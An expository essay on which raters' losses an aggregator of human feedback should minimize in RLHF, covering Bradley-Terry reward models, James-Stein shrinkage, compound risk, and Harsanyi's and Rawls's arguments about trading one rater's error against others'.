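# Whose loss should an aggregator of human feedback minimize?

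## Many raters, one aggregator, and the choice of a loss

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems produce. A person might pick the better of two answers to the same question, score a single answer from 0 to 100, or flag it as harmful. A *rater* is anyone whose judgments are used to train or oversee a system. Raters disagree, often sharply, and an *aggregator* is the rule that turns their judgments into estimates, a ranking or a single verdict. It can be as simple as an average or a majority vote. In the standard way of training language models, developers don't choose the aggregator explicitly; it comes with the statistical model they fit to the raters' choices.

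Every aggregator makes errors, and two aggregators working from the same ratings can err at the expense of different people. An average of ten scores is close to the raters in the middle and far from the one at the edge. A rule that protects the rater at the edge fits the other nine less well overall. Statisticians compare such rules by assigning each error a number, called the *loss*, and looking for the rule that keeps the losses small. Ten raters have ten losses, so someone must decide which of them to count, and how, before "small" has a definite meaning.

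### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect comparisons from raters and use them to fit a *reward model*, which scores any answer the system might give. They then adjust the system to produce answers with higher scores.

The link between comparisons and scores is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Suppose that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality $r(x,y)$. The probability that a rater prefers $y$ to a rival answer $y'$ then depends only on the gap between the two qualities:

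$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

When the scores are equal, each answer is equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, and a reward of 4.2 means nothing on its own. The model is popular because it is convenient. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it yields a simple training loss and that people can use it without believing that human values really are single numbers.

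Fitting the reward model means finding the scores under which the raters' actual choices are most probable. In practice developers minimize the sum

$$\sum \log\left(1+e^{-(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that a rater chose and $y^-$ the one that the rater rejected. A comparison that the scores predict correctly with a gap of 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum. One that they get wrong by the same gap adds about 3.05.

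The sum runs over comparisons, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The formula doesn't include the rater's identity, so a thousand comparisons from one rater count exactly as much as the same thousand from a thousand people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) states the underlying assumption that all raters share one preference mechanism.

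This is current practice at scale. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model for image generators. After removing careless voters and low-quality prompts, its developers had around five million pairwise votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, on images from more than a hundred models. They then took the language model Qwen3.6-27B and added one output that gives each image a single Bradley–Terry score. The score depends only on the prompt and the image, so it is the same for two voters with opposite tastes.

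Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. Halpern and colleagues explain this with a theorem. Given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in setting the scores, the fit ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn rival. A wins 60% of the time against either rival. B wins 40% of the time against A but always against C, for an average of 70%. So the fit favors broad acceptability over a narrow majority. That may well be sensible, but choosing this training objective means choosing a voting rule.

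### A working model of one rater

Scores are easier to analyze than comparisons, and the statistical results that bear on the choice of a loss mostly concern a simpler setting. Let rater $i$ have a true value $\theta_i$: the average score that this rater would give to some output, or to some kind of output, if it were possible to ask again and again without the rater tiring or remembering. Nobody observes $\theta_i$. The data consist of a few ratings, whose average is $X_i$. The normal model takes $X_i$ to follow a bell curve around $\theta_i$ with variance $V_i$:

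$$X_i \sim N(\theta_i, V_i)$$

The variance shrinks as the rater supplies more ratings. If single ratings scatter around $\theta_i$ with a standard deviation of 20 points, four ratings give $V_i = 400/4 = 100$, a standard deviation of 10 points. A hundred ratings reduce the standard deviation to 2 points. The *raw estimate* for rater $i$ uses only that rater's data. In this model it is $X_i$, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of $\theta_i$ that makes the observed data most probable.

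Real raters differ as they do in the model. PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on language models, covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026). In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a separate correction for each PRISM rater because some compress the 0–100 scale, some stretch it, and some start from a different baseline. A single correction for the whole pool describes an average that may not match any actual rater.

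The model's assumptions that $\theta_i$ exists and that $V_i$ is known are shakier. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some responses express a stable preference, some a weak one that the question itself helped to create, and some no preference at all, in which case there is no $\theta_i$ for $X_i$ to measure. In practice, $V_i$ has to be estimated from repeated ratings, which are often missing. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied a collection of social media posts with three annotators each, too few to determine the cause of a 2–1 split. The paper acknowledges that such a split may come from a real difference over where hate speech begins or from one annotator misreading the post.

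### Loss, risk and the uses of bias

Write $\hat\theta_i$ for the aggregator's estimate of $\theta_i$. The usual loss is squared error, $(\hat\theta_i - \theta_i)^2$, under which a miss of 20 points counts four times as much as a miss of 10. Since the data are noisy, the same rule will do well on some days and badly on others, and its *risk* is its expected loss at a given truth, averaged over that noise. Two versions of risk matter here:

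$$R_i = E\left[(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2\right], \qquad R_{\text{total}} = \sum_i R_i$$

$R_i$ is the *individual risk* of rater $i$, and $R_{\text{total}}$ is the *total risk* over all raters. Dividing the total by the number of raters gives what Herbert Robbins called compound risk. Robbins introduced the idea in 1950 for a series of independent problems of the same form, and allowed the decision in each to use the data from all of them (Zhang, 2003, *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods*).

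Squared-error risk equals variance plus squared bias. *Variance* is the scatter of the estimate around its own average, and *bias* is the distance between that average and the truth. The raw estimate has no bias, so its risk is just $V_i$. A biased rule can have much lower risk because it can reduce variance by far more than it adds in squared bias.

For a rater with $V_i = 100$ and a true value of 56, the unbiased raw estimate has a risk of 100. Moving the raw estimate halfway toward 50 gives $25 + 0.5X_i$. Multiplying $X_i$ by 0.5 cuts the variance to a quarter, or 25. The new estimate averages 53, so its bias is −3 and its squared bias is 9. Its risk is 25 + 9 = 34, about a third of the raw estimate's risk.

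The gain depends on the rater's true value. For a rater whose true value is 80, the same rule reports 65 on average, so the squared bias is 225 and the risk rises to 250. The rule lowers risk only for raters whose true values are within about 17 points of 50. Moving estimates part of the way toward a common value is called *shrinkage*, and it affects raters unequally. With nine raters at 56 and one at 80, the halfway rule lowers the total risk from 1,000 to 556 but multiplies the tenth rater's risk by two and a half.

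Which of two rules has the lower risk can depend on the unknown truth. One rule *dominates* another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least some truths. *Statistical decision theory* (Kasy, 2026) gives students a simple case in which a researcher has several equally noisy observations of one quantity and can report either their average or only the first. The average has the lower risk at every possible truth, so it dominates. A rule that no other rule dominates is *admissible*. This is a weak requirement, since even a rule that ignores the data and reports 50 for every rater meets it. No other rule can match that rule's risk of zero when the truth is 50.

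Admissibility also depends on the loss. For a single rater under squared error, the raw estimate is admissible. With the same data and noise, but a loss that sums the squared errors of three or more raters, the raw estimates are jointly inadmissible. Stein (1956) proved this for equal variances in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*.

Kasy draws a parallel with welfare economics in which possible states of the world take the place of people. Dominance corresponds to Pareto dominance, where one arrangement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Averaging risk with weights corresponds to a social welfare function, and minimizing the worst case corresponds to John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. An aggregator of human feedback has to make these trade-offs across both possible states of the world and actual people.

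### Three tasks under one name

The normal model gives every rater a separate $\theta_i$, to be estimated separately. Much feedback serves other purposes, and discussions of "aggregating preferences" tend to conflate three tasks.

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The chatbot answers, warmly and in tidy paragraphs, that the two are safe to take together, but the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Ten people score the answer from 0 to 100. Eight laypeople give it 90, 85, 85, 80, 80, 75, 75 and 70, and two pharmacists give it 20 and 10. The average is 67.

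One task is to estimate each rater's own value. There are then ten true values and ten estimates, and all ten estimates can be right at once. A developer who wants to tailor the chatbot to each user needs these estimates. If every rater scored the answer only once, part of the spread is noise, and shrinking the estimates somewhat toward 67 might help. But reporting 67 for everyone would misdescribe the pharmacists badly.

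A different task is to choose a *common verdict*, one score or decision that applies to everybody. The developer may have only one model to train and need only one reward for this answer. Suppose the ten raters have scored the answer so often that we know every $\theta_i$ exactly, and each equals the score above. A common verdict would still differ from nearly every rater's score. If it were 67, the squared error would be 9 for the layperson at 70 and 3,249 for the pharmacist at 10. More data cannot reduce these errors because they come from disagreement among the raters, so the remaining problem is how to compromise.

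The task may instead be to establish a fact, such as whether the combination is dangerous, using the raters' judgments as evidence. The answer doesn't depend on what any rater thinks, and neither a score of 67 nor the 8–2 vote in the chatbot's favor settles it. Suppose, for illustration, that laypeople judge the safety of such answers correctly 55% of the time and pharmacists 95% of the time, that all ten err independently, and that the odds start out even. The eight laypeople then favor "safe" by a factor of $(0.55/0.45)^8$, which is about 5, while the two pharmacists favor "dangerous" by $(0.95/0.05)^2 = 361$. Together, their judgments put the odds at about 72 to 1 that the combination is dangerous. The person about to take the pills, who has the most at stake, is not among the ten raters.

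Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of votes: as expressions of differing tastes, among which an election finds a compromise, and as noisy perceptions of a correct outcome. The second view goes back to Condorcet in the eighteenth century, who supposed that each voter ranks any two candidates correctly with a probability above one half. Conitzer and Sandholm asked which common voting rules give the best guess at the correct outcome under some pattern of independent errors. The Borda rule does, but some others do not. This matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by Borda score. The same ranking can therefore be read as a compromise or as an estimate of the truth, and a reader cannot tell from the ranking which one the developer wanted.

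The instructions to raters often don't make it clear either. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to new cases, supply independent evidence about some fact or about a community's standards, or hold some authority to decide, as a representative sample of the public. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model that learned from human feedback, to their own preferences, and they screened raters for agreement with themselves. In effect, the raters reported what the researchers would have said. Yet the instructions told raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless," and Coyne observes that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or the rater's own opinion.

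Different raters will interpret a request for a rating differently. In the warfarin case, the laypeople may be reporting how much they liked the answer while the pharmacists report that it could hurt someone, and the average of 67 then mixes two different quantities. Coyne recommends splitting feedback into separate dimensions and treating each according to the raters' role in it, which here would mean asking pharmacists about the bleeding and everyone about the tone. Conversely, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* suggests that averaging may present a value judgment as a fact, though it offers this as a hypothesis, based on one dataset and only the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts.

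### Four candidate answers

Liu and colleagues consider the choice of target to be the central statistical challenge that differing raters pose. Before fitting a richer model, they argue, one has to decide whether to estimate an average utility, a subgroup's, an individual's or some robust aggregate. In terms of loss, there are four main candidates:

1. The aggregator should minimize the sum of all raters' losses, so that a large error for one rater is acceptable if it buys enough accuracy for the others.
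2. The aggregator should answer to each rater separately, and should not make the estimate for any one of them much worse in order to improve the total.
3. The aggregator should minimize the loss of the worst-off rater, whoever that turns out to be.
4. The aggregator should minimize the losses of the people who bear the consequences of a wrong verdict, whether or not they rated anything.

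## The case for minimizing total error over all raters

An aggregator that minimizes the sum of all raters' losses will sometimes give one rater a worse estimate to give the others better ones. The mathematical argument for accepting this trade is that the aggregator can achieve a lower sum than it would by estimating each rater from that rater's data alone, and with three or more raters it can do so whatever the true values are. The ethical argument is that people would want to minimize the sum if they didn't know which rater they were going to be.

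### A thousand yes-or-no decisions

Robbins illustrated his compound problem with an example in which every true value is either +1 or −1. Suppose that 1,000 people each approve (+1) or disapprove (−1) of some kind of chatbot answer, and that a developer has one noisy reading $X_i$ from each person, with a standard deviation of 1 around the true value. The developer must decide whether each person approves or disapproves, with a loss of 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct decision.

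For one person in isolation, the natural rule is to go by the sign of $X_i$, which is wrong 15.9% of the time. But if 900 of the 1,000 people approve, a reading slightly below zero more probably comes from an approver with unlucky noise than from one of the 100 disapprovers. When a proportion $p$ approve, the rule with the fewest expected mistakes decides "approves" whenever

$$X_i > \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

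For $p = 0.9$, the cutoff is about −1.1 and the average error rate falls to 7.0%, but the rule misclassifies more than half of the disapprovers.

The developer doesn't know $p$ but can estimate it from the readings. Their average estimates $2p-1$, so an average of 0.8 gives an estimate of $p = 0.9$, and with 1,000 people the standard error is only 1.6 percentage points. Robbins built decision rules on such estimates and called the method an attempt to "lift ourselves by our own bootstraps." Zhang explains that as the number of cases grows, the average risk of these rules approaches the lowest that a common cutoff could achieve with $p$ known, for every possible sequence of true values. Everyone's readings improve the decisions as a group, even though one person's noise carries no information about another's.

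### Average risk as the risk of a random draw

The proportion $p$ behaves like a probability in this example, even though nobody drew the 1,000 people at random. Robbins's identity explains why.

Take any rule that applies the same function $t$ to every case, so that rater $i$'s estimate is $t(X_i)$. Its risk for a rater depends only on that rater's true value. Call it $r(\theta) = E_\theta[L(t(X),\theta)]$, where $L$ is the loss. The compound risk is then the plain average of $r(\theta_1), \ldots, r(\theta_n)$. Now write the $n$ true values on slips of paper, put them in a hat and draw one. Each slip has a chance of $1/n$, so the expected risk for the value drawn is the same average. With $G_n$ for the distribution of the slips,

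$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n E\left[L(t(X_i),\theta_i)\right] = \int E_\theta\left[L(t(X),\theta)\right]\,dG_n(\theta)$$

The right-hand side is a *Bayes risk*, the expected loss when the truth is drawn from a known distribution, called the prior. The best common function for a fixed list of raters is therefore the Bayes rule, the function that minimizes this risk, with the list as its prior. Under squared error, this rule averages the true values on the list, weighting each by how probable it makes the observed reading. This result follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds even if an adversary picked the true values.

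Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, imagines an oracle who reveals the true values in order of size but not which case has which value. His example has 1,500 cases with a noise variance of 1. A third of the true values lie between −1.7 and −0.7 and the rest between 0.7 and 2.7. The raw estimates have an average risk of 1. The Bayes rule lowers this to 0.563 by using the oracle's list as the prior. The *empirical Bayes* method instead estimates the list from the 1,500 readings and uses that estimate as the prior. Its average risk is 0.571, nearly as low as with the oracle's list. With 150 cases it would be about 0.64.

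An oracle could do better still by using all the readings together to estimate each case. Greenshtein and Ritov (2019), in *Comment*, a reply to Efron, take two cases whose true values are known to be −1 and 1, in unknown order. If the readings are 0 and 4, the best single function applied to each reading separately gives estimates of about 0 and 1. But the second case is almost certainly the one at 1, which leaves −1 for the first. Using the readings jointly cuts the average risk in this problem by 48%. The advantage fades in large pools. Under mild conditions, the gap between the two oracles' average risks is of order $1/n$ for $n$ cases, although in one simulation with widely scattered true values it was still large at 150 cases.

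### Stein's theorem

Robbins's guarantees concern large numbers of cases. Stein's result needs only three. Assume that every rater's noise has the same variance, and measure scores in standard deviations of the noise from some point fixed in advance, such as the middle of the scale. Then $X_i \sim N(\theta_i, 1)$ and the raw estimates have a total risk of $n$. The James–Stein estimator is

$$\hat\theta_i = \left(1 - \frac{n-2}{S}\right)X_i, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^n X_j^2$$

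The estimates hardly move when the readings are mostly far from the fixed point, because $S$ is then large, and they move a lot when the readings are close to it. Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that for $n \ge 3$ the total risk of this rule is below $n$ whatever the true values are.

One can see why some shrinkage should help. The expected value of $X_i^2$ is $\theta_i^2 + 1$, so the expected value of $S$ exceeds the sum of the squared true values by $n$. Noise spreads the readings out, and pulling them in offsets this. It is much less obvious that the pull is safe when the fixed point is a terrible guess. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a short proof, which starts from an identity that holds for any three numbers:

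$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)^2 = (X_i-\hat\theta_i)^2 - (X_i-\theta_i)^2 + 2(\hat\theta_i-\theta_i)(X_i-\theta_i)$$

Sum this over the raters and take expectations. The middle term contributes $-n$, because each reading has variance 1. The expectation of the last product is the covariance between $\hat\theta_i$ and $X_i$, since $X_i - \theta_i$ averages zero. Therefore

$$R_{\text{total}} = E\sum_i (X_i-\hat\theta_i)^2 - n + 2\sum_i \operatorname{cov}(\hat\theta_i, X_i)$$

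The covariance measures how closely an estimate follows the noise in its own reading. *Stein's identity* turns it into something computable. Hold the other readings fixed, and write $h(x)$ for the estimate as a function of rater $i$'s reading $x$ and $\varphi$ for the standard bell curve. The slope of $\varphi(x-\theta_i)$ is $-(x-\theta_i)\varphi(x-\theta_i)$, so integration by parts gives

$$\int h(x)(x-\theta_i)\varphi(x-\theta_i)\,dx = \int h'(x)\varphi(x-\theta_i)\,dx$$

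The boundary terms vanish because the bell curve falls off faster than $h$ can grow. Averaging over the other readings gives $\operatorname{cov}(\hat\theta_i, X_i) = E[\partial\hat\theta_i/\partial X_i]$.

It remains to insert the James–Stein estimator. It moves each reading by $(n-2)X_i/S$, and the squares of these moves add up to $(n-2)^2/S$. The derivative of each estimate is

$$\frac{\partial\hat\theta_i}{\partial X_i} = 1 - (n-2)\left(\frac{1}{S} - \frac{2X_i^2}{S^2}\right)$$

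Since the $X_i^2$ add up to $S$, the derivatives add up to $n - (n-2)^2/S$. Putting the pieces together,

$$R_{\text{total}} = E\left[\frac{(n-2)^2}{S}\right] - n + 2n - 2E\left[\frac{(n-2)^2}{S}\right] = n - E\left[\frac{(n-2)^2}{S}\right]$$

Because $S$ is a sum of squares, the last expectation is positive whenever $n$ exceeds 2, so the total risk is below $n$. With two raters, the factor $n-2$ is zero and the estimator returns the raw estimates.

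The true values affect the size of the saving but never its sign. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, give the bound

$$R_{\text{total}} \le n - \frac{(n-2)^2}{n-2+\sum_i\theta_i^2}$$

For ten raters whose true values all equal the fixed point, shrinkage lowers the total risk from 10 to 2. If each true value is one standard deviation away, the total risk is at most 6.4. At five standard deviations it could be as high as 9.75, so the improvement may be too small to matter, but even a badly chosen fixed point doesn't raise the total risk above 10. When $S$ is smaller than $n-2$, the shrinkage factor turns negative and moves estimates past the fixed point. Replacing a negative factor with zero lowers the total risk further.

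### Letting the raters choose the target

Usually no fixed point suggests itself, and the natural target is the raters' own average, $\bar X$. In the original units, with noise variance $V$, the estimator becomes

$$\hat\theta_i = \bar X + \left(1 - \frac{(n-3)V}{S}\right)(X_i - \bar X), \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^n (X_j - \bar X)^2$$

Estimating the target uses up one dimension of the data, so $n-3$ replaces $n-2$ and the theorem requires at least four raters.

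In the warfarin example, the squared distances of the ten scores from their average of 67 add up to 7,110. If each person scored the answer once, with a noise variance of 400, the formula removes 7 × 400/7,110, or 39%, of each distance. The pharmacist who gave a 10 moves to 32, and the layperson who gave a 90 moves to 81. If the same ten numbers were instead averages of four ratings each, the noise variance would be 100. Noise would then account for less of the disagreement, so the formula would remove only 10% of each distance, moving the pharmacist to 16 and the layperson to 88.

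The same formula comes out of an empirical Bayes argument. Suppose that the true values follow a bell curve with mean $M$ and variance $A$. Bayes's rule then gives

$$\hat\theta_i = M + \left(1-\frac{V}{A+V}\right)(X_i - M)$$

The rule keeps each estimate close to its reading when raters truly differ a great deal, so that $A$ is large, and moves it toward $M$ when they differ little, because most of the reading's distance from $M$ is then probably noise. The developer knows neither $M$ nor $A$, but can estimate what the rule needs from the readings, which have mean $M$ and variance $A+V$. $\bar X$ estimates the mean, and $(n-3)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of $1/(A+V)$. Substituting both into the rule gives the James–Stein estimator. One person's data can therefore bear on an unrelated person's estimate, despite the old complaint that it can't, because the other raters provide evidence of how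 much raters differ and so how far to trust an unusual reading.

Having to estimate the prior adds surprisingly little risk. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* calculates the expected total risk for the version with a fixed target, ten cases, and true values that vary as much as the noise. In units of $V$, the risk is 10 for the raw estimates, 5 for the Bayes rule with $A$ known, and 6 for James–Stein.

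If the true values don't follow a bell curve, the theorem still holds, because its proof never used a prior, but the developer loses some of the possible gain. James–Stein moves every reading by the same fraction of its distance from the target. In Efron's example with two separate groups, if the true values lie evenly within each group, no rule of that form can bring the average risk below about 0.68, while the more flexible empirical Bayes method achieved 0.571. So a pool of raters that splits into camps calls for a more flexible method than the textbook formula, even when only total error matters.

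### Eighteen batters

Statisticians were slow to use any of this. The reasons Efron and Morris list include mistrust of the summed loss and a feeling that the gains couldn't be worth the effort. At a meeting in 1972, the statistician John Tukey estimated the practical gains at no more than ten percent.

Efron and Morris tested the estimator on 18 major league baseball players, using each player's batting average (the share of attempts that end in a hit) over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of it. Predicting how often a rater will flag chatbot answers from the fraction flagged among the first 45 would be much the same problem. They included one outstanding hitter, Roberto Clemente, because they expected an extreme case to be difficult for the method. The other 17 were all players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 attempts in either of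 two weekly reports.

They first transformed the averages to a scale on which the noise variance is close to 1 for every player. The estimator then moved each player's average 79% of the way to the group mean. On this scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunk ones, a ratio of 3.5. The raw total is close to the 18 that the model predicts, since each of the 18 averages has an expected squared error of about 1. For the shrunk averages, the version of Stein's risk formula for shrinking toward the grand mean gives a forecast of about 6.1, using only the early-season data.

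Fifteen of the 18 shrunk estimates were closer to the truth than the raw ones. Frank Robinson started the season at .378, the estimator predicted .286, and he hit .298 from then on. Thurman Munson started at .178 with a prediction of .244 and went on to hit .316. Shrinkage did worse for Clemente, Ron Swoboda and Ellie Rodriguez. The rest-of-season averages stand in for the truth here, and they are a little noisy. That noise adds about the same error to both methods, so if anything the comparison understates the advantage of shrinkage.

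Eighteen players are a small sample, and Efron and Morris, who chose them, favored the method, though they state that the examples in their paper were the first and only ones they considered. The theorem doesn't depend on these examples, but they show that the reduction in total error can be large with ordinary data and a modest number of cases, contrary to Tukey's guess.

### Not knowing which rater one will be

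Minimizing total error clearly makes sense for someone who bears the consequences of all the errors. Efron mentions an insurance actuary planning next year's rates, who could value a 40% cut in average error even if the cases were a mixture of traffic accidents and flood damage. A company that tailors a chatbot to thousands of users may be in the same position. But each user is affected only by the error in their own chatbot, and needs some other reason to care about the total.

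The economist John Harsanyi offered such a reason in papers of 1953 and 1955. He asked what a person would prefer for society if self-interest couldn't distort the choice. Harsanyi's device was an observer who must choose between social arrangements while facing, in his words, "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual" (the essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes the 1955 passage at length). If the observer is rational about risk, in the sense of the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had laid down, the observer ranks uncertain prospects by their expected utility. With $n$ equally likely places to land in, the expected utility is

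$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n U_i$$

where $U_i$ is the utility of person $i$. So the impartial observer wants the highest average utility. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, adds that for a fixed population this is the same as wanting the highest sum.

Putting oneself in someone's place means taking on their tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi writes person $i$'s utility from a position $A_i$ as $V(A_i, R_i)$, where $R_i$ stands for the psychological traits that make $i$'s preferences differ from other people's. An observer who imagines being the pharmacist therefore has to care about drug interactions the way a pharmacist does.

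Suppose the observer must choose an aggregator while having an equal chance of turning out to be any of the $n$ raters. If a rater's loss of utility is proportional to the squared error in that rater's estimate, the observer's expected loss is proportional to $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$, which is Robbins's compound risk. Harsanyi's lottery over people is the same random draw as in Robbins's identity. This connection is inferred from the two formulas, not taken from either author's papers. Robbins uses the draw as a mathematical convenience, and its moral weight comes from Harsanyi's argument rather than from the identity alone.

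In the earlier example with nine raters at 56 and one at 80, Harsanyi's observer would accept the rule that moves every estimate halfway toward 50, despite a one-in-ten chance of being the rater it harms. An observer who didn't know the true values might hesitate, because the halfway rule does badly when raters are far from 50. James–Stein removes that worry because its average risk is lower than that of the raw estimates at every set of true values. The observer can therefore prefer it to them without any opinion about what raters believe. The strongest point in favor of minimizing the total is that people with completely different expectations about the raters could all agree, in advance, to give up the raw estimates.

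Philosophers and economists have objected to the inference from impartiality to averaging. John Rawls argued that it applies a principle suited to one person's choices to a whole society, and so fails to take seriously the distinction between persons. *Avoiding Risks Behind the Veil of Ignorance* argues that parties to a social contract have no good reason to think as if they were equally likely to be anyone.

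Harsanyi's observer faces one lottery over who they will be and another over what will happen to that person, and must be indifferent between the two kinds. Grant, Kajii and colleagues show that this more technical commitment forces the observer to ignore both fairness and people's differing attitudes to risk. An aggregator involves both lotteries too, since the observer doesn't know which rater they will be or how the noise in the ratings will turn out. Suppose that under one rule each of ten raters has an expected loss of 100, while under another nine raters have an expected loss of zero and the tenth, whom everyone could name beforehand, has 1,000. The totals are equal, so Harsanyi's observer has no preference between the two rules, though many people would have one.

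### Weights, units and symmetry

Someone who accepts the observer must still accept three more assumptions before adding up squared errors. The first is that each rater counts once. Harsanyi's equal chances guarantee this, but a developer might want to give more weight to groups that the list of raters underrepresents. Robbins's identity is easy to adapt to unequal weights, because the draw from the hat can favor some slips over others. Stein's theorem is harder to adapt, because doubling a rater's weight in the total has the same mathematical effect as doubling that rater's noise variance, and the theorem was stated above for equal variances.

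Maruyama, Brown and George (2022) explain in *Ensemble minimaxity of James-Stein estimators* that when variances are unequal, the version of James–Stein that shrinks every case by one common factor can fail to dominate the raw estimates. It is certain to fail when one case has more than half of the total variance, which can easily happen with human feedback. If each score has a noise variance of 400, and one rater gives a single score while nine others give a hundred each, the first rater's average has a variance of 400 and the others have 4 each, so the first accounts for 400 of the total 436. A modified estimator is safe for any variances, but it typically shrinks the most reliable estimates the most, which is the opposite of what one would want. Maruyama and colleagues propose a rule that shrinks the noisier estimates more. In exchange, they accept a weaker guarantee that total risk is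 no higher than for the raw estimates when averaged over true values drawn from a normal distribution centered on the target, whatever its spread.

Efron and Morris took a similar approach to infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador, where some samples were much smaller than others. One city had a measured rate of 0.293 relative to expectation, with a standard deviation of 0.304, and they shrank it to 0.035. Another had a rate of 0.214, with a standard deviation of 0.039, and they shrank it only to 0.192. A developer could likewise shrink the estimates for occasional raters more than those for prolific ones.

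Adding errors across raters also requires comparable units, as Harsanyi says of adding different people's utilities. Scoring everything from 0 to 100 doesn't guarantee this. A 10-point error is half the range of someone who only gives scores between 40 and 60, but a tenth of the range of someone who uses the entire scale. The PRISM raters differ in roughly this way. Harsanyi thought that economists had exaggerated the difficulty, and that a comparison between people can be mistaken without being meaningless. In his account, adding utilities doesn't require a common zero point. Shrinkage toward the grand mean does benefit from one, because different baselines make raters look more different than they are, so shrinkage reduces total error by less.

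Finally, the argument for a single common function depends on the cases being *exchangeable*, meaning that nothing known in advance tells them apart. Greenshtein and Ritov call this assumption very restrictive and think it rarely holds in real problems. Where raters differ in known ways, a developer can divide them into groups and estimate each group's distribution separately, but each group then has less data. In the warfarin example, the two pharmacists would form a group too small for either version of James–Stein to improve on their raw scores.

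## The case for protecting each rater's own estimate

Stein's theorem guarantees a lower total risk, but the risk for an individual case can still rise. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* demonstrates this with a simulation of ten cases. Nine of the true values lie between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth is 4.00, all in standard deviations of the noise. Over 1,000 simulated sets of readings, shrinking the estimates toward zero lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. The average squared error fell from about 1 to between 0.58 and 0.88 for each of the first nine cases, but rose from 1.08 to 2.04 for the tenth.

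Together the nine gained 2.95 and the tenth lost 0.96, which is a good result for someone who bears all ten losses. But the tenth rater bears only their own loss, and their estimate would have had half the error if the aggregator had ignored everyone else. The book says that statistical practice remains conservative about protecting individual inferences from "the tyranny of the majority", and gives this as a reason raw estimates are still so popular.

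The pattern extends beyond those ten numbers. In *Precision of individual estimators in simultaneous estimation of parameters*, Rao and Shinozaki (1978) worked out the bias and mean squared error of each separate estimate under Stein-type rules. They found that some individual estimates have larger errors than the raw ones and others have smaller, and they computed the ranges of true values for which shrinkage helps.

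### How much one rater can lose

Efron and Morris state that the risk for a single case under Stein's rule can be as large as $k/4$ times its raw risk, where $k$ is the number of cases. A rough calculation shows where the figure comes from. Put all the raters but one exactly at the fixed point and the last one $d$ standard deviations away. In a large pool, the sum of squares $S$ is then close to $k + d^2$, so the rule removes a fraction of about $k/(k+d^2)$ of each distance. For the last rater, this creates a bias of about

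$$\frac{kd}{k+d^2}$$

The bias is small when $d$ is small, because shrinkage has little distance to remove, and also when $d$ is very large, because the outlier inflates $S$ and so weakens the shrinkage. It peaks at $d = \sqrt{k}$, where the bias is $\sqrt{k}/2$ and its square is $k/4$.

Suppose that 100 people each give 100 ratings, and the noise in each person's average has a standard deviation of 2 points. The worst position is then 10 standard deviations from the fixed point, or only 20 points. If 99 people sit at 50 and one at 70, the rule gives an estimate of about 60 for the person at 70. It cuts the total risk from 400 to about 205, but about half of what remains falls on that one person, whose risk rises about 25-fold, from 4 to about 100. This multiple grows with the pool and could reach 250 with 1,000 raters, even though the argument for minimizing the total looks most attractive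 when the pool is large.

### Which raters lose

The worst case requires an odd arrangement of true values. To see who loses in a more ordinary pool, suppose that the developer knows the mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$ of the true values, which the empirical Bayes argument called $M$ and $A$ and had to estimate. All raters have the same noise variance $V$. The Bayes rule then keeps a share $w = \tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$ of each reading's distance from $\mu$. Its variance is $w^2V$, and its bias is $(1-w)$ times the rater's distance from the mean. The individual risk is therefore

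$$R_i = w^2V + (1-w)^2(\theta_i-\mu)^2$$

The rater loses if this exceeds $V$, the risk of the raw estimate. Rearranging gives

$$(\theta_i-\mu)^2 > V\,\frac{1-w^2}{(1-w)^2} = V\,\frac{1+w}{1-w}$$

Since $1+w = (2\tau^2+V)/(\tau^2+V)$ and $1-w = V/(\tau^2+V)$, the condition simplifies to

$$(\theta_i-\mu)^2 > 2\tau^2+V$$

Rao derives an equivalent condition in *Some Comments on the Minimum Mean Square Error as a Criterion* (1980). The rule that moved every estimate halfway toward 50 had $V = \tau^2 = 100$, so its limit was $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17 points.

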